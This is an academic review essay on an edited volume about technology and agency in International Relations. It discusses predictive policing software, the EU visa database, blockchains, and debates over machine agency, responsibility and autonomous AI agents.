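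Six of the departments used PRECOBS, a commercial German program that mainly forecasts domestic burglaries. It relies on the "near repeats" theory that professional burglars pick a promising neighbourhood and strike several times before moving on. The program compares the time, method, loot, type of housing and location of each new burglary with set criteria. If they match, it issues an alert for the surrounding area. PRECOBS mostly automates analysis that people used to do by hand, and Egbert and Leese find little "artificial intelligence" or "Big Data" in it. But it works fast enough for the police to act while the burglar may still be active.

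Egbert and Leese describe an officer in a Swiss police station who runs the program on a Monday morning in 2016 and checks each alert against the underlying data. He rejects one because the break-in seems to have more to do with relationship trouble than with a professional burglar. He confirms the others and sends them on with maps and recommendations. One morning does not show how often officers reject alerts, and Egbert and Leese note that operators can find it hard to challenge a machine's results, so the departments introduced safeguards to support them.

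Other findings are unlikely to depend on Kaufmann's mix of interviews. Crime reports usually become more reliable as an investigation continues, but a forecast is useful only while the burglar is still in the area. Departments therefore have to choose between running the program on unreliable data and getting a good forecast too late. They also have almost no way of tracking whether patrols follow the alerts, so they have to convince officers that the alerts are worth following. If they fail, the algorithm may have no effect outside the police station.

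Most of Kaufmann's interviewees expected the software to make policing more efficient. The German and Swiss departments could not show that it prevented burglaries, because too many other things affect burglary numbers. According to Egbert and Leese, success was then redefined in evaluations as better data handling and communication. Those may be real benefits, but a department could get them by improving its databases, without forecasting.

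The two researchers also worry that officers will be more suspicious of people they meet in a marked area, which could make existing prejudice worse. This concern would remain even if the forecasts were accurate, because almost everyone walking down a street with a high risk of burglary on a given night is innocent. *Critical Perspectives on Predictive Policing* (Galis, Gundhus and Vradis, 2025), a collection on the social, legal and ethical side of such tools, also treats data analytics as a challenge to citizens' rights.

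### Europe's visa database

Georgios Glouftsios examines the European Union's Visa Information System (VIS) in chapter 8, "Designing digital borders". The VIS connects consulates, border guards, migration offices and police in the Schengen area, where most internal border checks have ended. They use it to share data on short-stay visa applicants, including a photograph and ten fingerprints. Before the VIS, someone turned down by one country's consulate could apply at another's, which often knew nothing of the first application.

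Glouftsios uses ethnographic fieldwork and interviews with experts to examine how this system came about. According to Leese and Hoijtink's summary of the chapter, the design took several years of feasibility studies, calculations, political negotiations, drafts and redrafts. EU officials and security experts shaped the design, and so did servers, network cables and algorithms, because the plans had to work with them. Glouftsios recommends studying the meetings at which officials, police, lawyers and engineers discuss what they need. Aradau and colleagues discuss this approach, and Aradau concludes that following the technical experts is not enough.

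The fingerprints show why the design stage deserves this attention. An applicant could once hide an earlier refusal by getting a new passport, but a fingerprint search will now find it. The consular officer who runs the search may refuse the visa, but others decided much earlier whether such a search would be possible and who could run it. A scholar who studied only the officer's decision would overlook these people, and could just as easily overlook the weapons designers who choose between consent and veto.

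Work on these systems continues after they are designed, as Glouftsios argues in two publications. *Engineering Digitised Borders* (Glouftsios, 2021) covers both the design of the VIS and the work of keeping it running and secure. *Governing Border Security Infrastructures* (Glouftsios, 2021) looks at eu-LISA, the EU agency that maintains such systems. He argues that the systems help to govern travellers but are also unruly and have to be governed themselves. Nobody notices the maintenance when the systems work, so researchers have largely ignored it. Kaufmann's life story of predictive policing programs doesn't treat maintenance as a separate stage either, although her interviewees describe the continuing work of feeding the programs new data.

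### From threat to finance to part of it

Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn's chapter is about blockchains. A blockchain is a record of transactions kept in identical copies on many computers. Each new block of entries contains a code calculated from the block before it, so anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain, and the other computers can detect the change. Bitcoin, launched in 2009, uses a blockchain to let people pay each other without a bank. Banks and regulators could see this as a threat.

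Campbell-Verduyn shows how this view gave way as established finance took up the technology. In Leese and Hoijtink's summary, blockchains gave their users power and legitimacy, and the users in turn influenced the blockchains. Campbell-Verduyn explains this through co-production, the idea that technology and social order develop together. A technology that seemed to challenge liberal finance after the 2008 crisis thus helped to extend it. Aradau connects the chapter to the question of who has authority in global financial regulation.

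The banks' adoption of blockchains is good evidence against the essentialist belief that a technology has a direction of its own, because banks could not have absorbed a technology that was bound to undermine them. It is weaker evidence against instrumentalists, who can say that the banks simply found a new tool. A reply to them has to show that the technology changed when banks adopted it, or that it changed the banks. Changes in the technology are easy to illustrate. Anyone can join Bitcoin's network, but a group of banks can restrict a shared ledger to approved members, which removes much of what made Bitcoin threatening. A change in the banks is harder to show, since banks that keep the same customers and regulators may have changed little except their bookkeeping.

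Campbell-Verduyn's edited volume on Bitcoin and global governance aims to replace both "utopian promises and dystopian fears" with an assessment of what blockchains do. He still takes this line in Posthuma's *Technology is no silver bullet* (2026), which reports his view that blockchain and artificial intelligence are impressive but far from miracle solutions, and his call for a broader public debate on how people develop and apply technology.

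### Who made the decisions

The E-International Relations reviewer of Hoijtink and Leese's book thinks that most of the chapters treat the decisions behind each technology "in a shallow way". The reviewer says they neglect organisational routines, the beliefs of key individuals, disputes between interest groups and how a technology affects its own later development. The reviewer suggests that NASA's organisation, or the personal outlook of Elon Musk or Bill Gates, could help explain what kind of technology people end up with.

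Kaufmann answers part of this complaint. Few accounts of an algorithm pay as much attention as hers to police forms, reporting habits and data cleaning, and she also reports disputes among developers. But her interviewees are anonymous, and she does not explain why a particular police chief bought a particular program. She criticizes the developer for leaving the choice between fairness and accuracy to policymakers instead of engaging with it himself, but she does not ask the policymakers about it. She raises the effect of arrests on later predictions but does not trace it in any one police force.

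Glouftsios does better on politics, since negotiations between institutions are his main subject. The reviewer undersells his chapter by mentioning it only for the new kinds of border control that biometric devices make possible. So the complaint is unfair to the chapter on the VIS and half right about the one on policing. It is a stronger objection to a comparison of levels of automation in weapons, which can show what each design does but not why an army chose it.

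The reviewer's own list of causes is incomplete, though. Egbert and Leese report that departments that did not want to develop their own software all adopted PRECOBS. It was the only commercial program of its kind available in German, which is enough to explain this without a visionary founder or a dispute between interest groups.

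## Objections, replies and the book's place in the field

### Acting or functioning

Bruno Maciel Santos, who reviewed Hoijtink and Leese's book for E-International Relations in October 2020, accepts that drones and algorithms change what people can do. But he thinks it is still open whether machines are "acting" or merely "functioning", and says the authors acknowledge this question without exploring it deeply. He sees machines as above all a product of human agency, because they "do only what they are designed to ...". He also wanted to hear more about the people behind each technology, which may reflect his own research. According to E-International Relations' *Author profile*, he was then a doctoral candidate in Brazil studying how governments make foreign policy decisions.

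The editors, Leese and Hoijtink, reply that they never claimed machines have a will. They call technologies political agents only "in the sense that they have effects on political action". Their dictionary definition does not quite support this, because it requires something to act or intervene before its effects count, and Santos is asking whether a machine can do that. If any effect is enough, a storm that delays an invasion has agency too. Bennett might accept that, but then "agency" would just mean "effect", with a misleading suggestion of purpose.

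*What We Talked About At ISA*, a 2011 post on the blog The Disorder of Things, offers a narrower test, defining agency as action that changes a "structural context". It criticises IR scholars for noticing technology only when it helps existing actors carry out existing strategies more efficiently. By this test, a faster computer in a consulate has an effect but no agency, while the EU's shared fingerprint search has agency because it changed what a refused applicant could achieve with a new passport. The distinction is useful, but the storm can also pass the test, because it can change what everyone is able to do.

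Olbrich, who wrote the chapter on satellite images, gave up the term "material agency" soon afterwards, conceding a good part of Santos's point. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Groningen (2020), he cites the editors' introduction on the subject but calls the phrase "an unfortunate choice of words" because people too easily confuse it with intentional action. He prefers "affordance", meaning the possibilities and limits that an object gives its users. For instance, a satellite lets analysts photograph a prison camp without permission, but an ordinary optical image cannot show them what is under a roof.

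The concession does little to weaken the case studies, since most of them would work just as well with the new word. The word fits less well where a machine does part of a task that people would otherwise do. Software that singles out a tank as a target has already done some of the work before the operator acts on any possibility it offers. In such cases it makes sense to speak of the agency of the whole system, as long as nobody takes this to mean that the software wanted anything.

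### Symmetry and power

Critics in IR have long objected that symmetry hides power. If a researcher describes a minister and a server in the same terms, the account may leave out the minister's authority. Aradau reads symmetry as a precaution for the start of an inquiry, which can still end by finding inequality. Her example is Olbrich's chapter, which she reads as showing that the production of evidence about North Korea is unequal. She wants researchers to ask who gets to speak, who counts as an expert and "who gets to be human".

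Aradau and colleagues also discuss Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which low-paid workers in the global South do small tasks that supplement the work of computers. Aradau sees an international division of labour in which the workers have few rights. Someone who traced only the flow of data would miss this and find a smoothly working network of people and machines. For this reason, she recommends feminist and post-colonial research on technology. She also thinks that STS scholars sometimes overlook violence and insecurity, and that IR scholars should keep both in view.

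Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Linda Monsees, who wrote the book's second chapter, prefer the concept of co-production. In Leese and Hoijtink's summary, they argue that IR scholars have paid too little attention to it, and that it brings back questions of global power, inequality and norms because it deals with how making scientific facts affects social hierarchies. People also use "co-production" for research in which various interested groups meet to share what they know. In Future Earth's interview *To be inclusive, you need more voices* (2014), Jasanoff explains that her version is much more about what things are and how they ought to be than about knowledge.

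Bentley Allan's research on the climate, which Olbrich discusses in his thesis, shows how an object and a norm developed together. Scientists first had to distinguish the climate from the weather. Then governments and the public had to be able to understand it, and finally people connected it to existing worries such as food supplies and national security. By the end, governments were supposed to manage the climate. At each step, a researcher can ask who took part and who had no say.

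This answers the objection better than symmetry does, because hierarchy is part of the question from the start. But scale remains a problem for research that follows particular networks. Daniel Nexon and Vincent Pouliot, whom Olbrich quotes, doubt that actor-network theory can "scale up" to wars or international organisations. A researcher who follows everyone involved in producing one satellite image may never find the alliance that explains why a government wanted it.

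Hoijtink raises a different difficulty in the interview. Bruno Latour, one of the founders of actor-network theory, once told an audience in Taiwan that researchers need messy methods to understand the world. His listeners answered that messiness was not productive in Taiwan's political situation. Aradau declines to judge the Taiwanese case, but accepts that the idea of contingency, that things could have been otherwise, can either reopen a debate that the powerful have closed or help people who want to spread doubt about established facts.

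### Who is responsible

If agency belongs to a whole system, nobody may seem responsible for what the system does. Leese and Hoijtink raise this problem in their introduction, asking whether the law can deal with actions that no human consciously carried out, and whether a machine could ever act in a morally responsible way. If it could not, they ask, who is responsible when the system does something its operator was unable to do? They say only that agency without intention "fundamentally complicates the causal chain of reasoning" behind responsibility, and then turn to research methods.

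In the interview, Hoijtink asks Aradau how researchers might hold mixtures of humans and machines accountable for violence and exclusion. Aradau answers by discussing the different meanings of politics and does not return to accountability, so the interview does not fill the gap.

Other scholars prefer a stricter idea of agency for this reason. The political theorist Diana Coole, whom Olbrich cites, is reluctant to drop reflection from the definition because nobody can hold to account an actor that cannot reflect on what it does. *AI and the future of IR* begins with individuals and formal organisations and examines how they qualify as moral agents. Including organisations helps because a defence ministry or a software company can then be responsible for a result no single employee chose.

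Still, the objection goes too far. Many people and things contributed to the 2003 blackout, but only those with a duty to prevent it were to blame. So shared agency is compatible with responsibility, provided that someone has worked out which duties each party has, and to whom, which the book does not do.

People also attribute agency to shift responsibility. Braun and colleagues describe the hunger strike of 23 refugees in Brussels in 2012. Belgian officials asked the strikers to sign a declaration that they did not want to be fed "until death follows". Signing would have made them rational citizens in full control of their bodies, and so responsible for their own deaths. An army that said its software had chosen the wrong target would do the reverse, attributing agency to the machine to avoid its own responsibility.

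Aradau distrusts the popular solution of building ethics into the technology, because rules written into a design treat everyone affected as the same universal person and are meant to produce the same result wherever the system runs. If the EU's visa database automatically sent every refused applicant a letter with the reasons, for example, a businesswoman with a lawyer could use it to appeal, but someone unable to read it could not. Aradau thinks researchers should instead study the disputes around such systems, because she sees politics as contesting the inequalities that a technology produces.

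Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) seem to take the opposite side in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*. They list twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns, and want armed forces to build human agency into such systems from before development until after use. But much of this does not involve fixed rules in code. A review after an attack, for instance, lets people argue about what the system did, which is close to what Aradau wants. Her preference for politics also has a weakness, because a family whose house was bombed by mistake needs someone to be liable, and continuing controversy is a poor substitute for that.

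### Machines that work alone

Leese and Hoijtink write that a closer look at technologies "usually reveals that they do not" act autonomously. They point to the staff behind the drone, the counterterrorism software and the security camera. This was a fair description of the systems they had in mind in 2019, but it fits much less well with the AI agents of late 2026, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without waiting for instructions.

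METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon". This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. METR has found that it has grown quickly, so people can now leave an agent alone with much longer tasks than they could a few years ago.

People still choose the task, give the agent access to computers and decide what to do with the result. When the agent succeeds half the time, they also have to find the wrong results, which can take a lot of work if the answers are hard to check. But their role is much smaller than that of a drone's crew. The editors' claim that most technologies work with humans rather than "in the place of humans" is now doubtful, at least for software. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they do not show that a visa system or a weapon can operate without staff.

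The editors need the remark about autonomy to reassure people who worry about machines acting alone. Their definition of agency does not depend on the remark, since it requires only effects. Their case against treating technology as a neutral tool does not depend on it either, and is stronger without it. Someone who leaves a software agent to write a program and comes back a day later to find it finished can hardly have controlled every step. Santos's claim that machines do only what they are designed to do is also weaker, because the designers of such an agent do not set its steps in advance.

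The relational account also holds, but researchers would have to apply it differently. Leese and Hoijtink say that things contribute to agency by interacting with humans "and other things", which covers an agent that interacts mostly with databases and test programs. A researcher studying such an agent would learn more from its logs than from observing its user.

Aradau thinks that talk of robots running the world undermines critical debate. *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) similarly sets aside the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI escapes human control, in favour of something "more mundane". This is sensible advice, but the contrast between mundane and autonomous AI has become less clear, since an agent that spends a day repairing an army's supply database is doing mundane work largely on its own.

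### Secret systems and a telephone line

Security agencies keep many of the systems in the book secret, and companies protect others as their property. When Leese asks how anyone can study such systems, Aradau first suggests studying the secrecy itself, by asking who knows a secret and who is kept from knowing it. She also advises treating secrecy as ordinary, since companies hide products from competitors and academics keep secrets when they promise interviewees anonymity.

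Researchers can then work around the boundary. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied nuclear weapons, called his method "polymorphic engagement", which means collecting many kinds of data from many places. Academics who do research for DARPA, the US military's research agency, often publish articles about that research. Leaks, lawsuits and public scandals reveal more, and Aradau recalls that some intelligence experts were happy that they could talk about their work after Edward Snowden's revelations.

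Aradau also considers it "very unlikely" that the US National Security Agency has technology beyond the state of the art in computer science. Since there are a limited number of classes of algorithms, outsiders can make a reasonable guess at what it uses. This reasoning works only as long as leading researchers publish their results, because the open literature is a poor guide if the best systems come from companies that don't publish. Knowing the type of algorithm also leaves out a lot about how a system works in practice. Kaufmann found, for example, that police predictions depend heavily on which officers fill in the database. Aradau herself warns that people with access to a technology may still not understand it, because even experts often find their own technology opaque.

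Other devices matter politically in visible ways. Aradau's example is the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which the two governments set up to avoid an accidental nuclear war. Without reading the messages, a researcher can see which capitals it connected and which it left out. The line also embodied the idea that nuclear war might start by mistake and that two leaders could stop it by communicating. When a Finnish farmer cut the cable while ploughing, ordinary farm work became part of relations between the superpowers.

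Aradau uses the example of the hotline to address the problem of scale. Leese asks her how a field that studies local practices can be useful to a discipline concerned with the international system. She replies that people produce "the international" in many places, with the help of objects such as hotlines, railways and weapons, so it is not simply given. The ploughed-up cable makes this plausible, but it does not show how much the hotline mattered. An explanation of why the Cold War stayed cold would still have to weigh the hotline against deterrence, arms control and luck.

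### Similar books and later research

Mark Salter's two-volume collection *Making Things International* (2015, 2016) covers more than Hoijtink and Leese's book. Salter starts from the idea that the world consists of things of every kind as well as people and their ideas, whereas Hoijtink and Leese concentrate on algorithms and robotic machines and ask how these affect agency. Salter compared efforts to bring objects into IR to a "party not quite in full swing", a remark Hoijtink and Leese quote to explain why more work is needed.

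Daniel McCarthy's *Technology and World Politics* (2018) introduces newcomers to different theories of technology side by side, and would suit a student who wants to choose between them. Hoijtink and Leese also let their contributors use several theories, but tie the case studies to a single question. According to the Living Library, *Technologies of International Relations*, edited by Carolin Kaltofen, Madeline Carr and Michele Acuto, has IR scholars of different generations interview each other about the role of technology in the discipline's major texts.

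Braun, Schindler and Wille are more interested in agency than in technology. One of the studies they introduce covers the 1999 Rambouillet conference, where several factions from Kosovo disagreed over who spoke for it. They had to turn "Kosovo" into a single party before anyone could sign an agreement in its name. Here "agency" clearly adds something to "effect", because the factions were already affecting the talks before anyone could act as Kosovo. Braun and his co-authors also complain that IR scholars who borrow from actor-network theory make too much of the claim that things can act and too little of the relations between them. The complaint applies to some of the editors' looser phrases, but hardly to Kaufmann's chapter.

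Later researchers have cited the book's introduction for general premises. Olbrich does so in his thesis before rejecting the term "material agency", but he contributed to the book, so his citation is not independent evidence of its influence. An analysis of how governments at the UN imagine human control over autonomous weapons cites the introduction for the idea that such weapons and international politics shape each other. It then examines the stories diplomats tell about control rather than observing people and machines at work.

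Both editors have continued to work on the subject. Leese later observed police departments with Simon Egbert. Hoijtink won a four-year Dutch research grant to study the politics of engineering autonomous weapons. She also co-wrote an article with Csernatoni, Broeders, Andersen and others (2025) on AI, geopolitics and war, which covers human–machine agency and the myths around AI. Its introduction takes up the French theorist Paul Virilio's idea that every technology contains the possibility of its own accident.

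Other recent research pursues similar questions, but it may have drawn on Latour and Suchman directly rather than on the book. Slavina (2025), in *AI as a Political Artefact*, uses actor-network theory to argue that design choices build norms into AI systems and so shape what people perceive and decide. *The Politics of Human-Machine Interaction in Military Technologies*, a 2025 panel of the British International Studies Association, traced the political changes caused by military technology to the interaction between technical processes and human decisions. *Who acts?*, a paper for the association's 2026 conference, calls for an idea of agency that goes beyond a choice between human and machine.

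That paper also describes agency as "under-theorised" in research on military AI. Møller Ølgaard and Hedling (2026), in *Navigating technological change*, likewise find that IR scholars who study everyday practices have not adequately accounted for digital technology. The complaint that the discipline overlooks technology had already appeared in the 2011 blog post, and Leese and Hoijtink made a similar one in 2019, although they cited about twenty works that did address technology. After fifteen years, it is hard to attribute the neglect to a shortage of concepts. Scholars may be more likely to persuade the rest of the discipline with a case like the visa database than with another new term.
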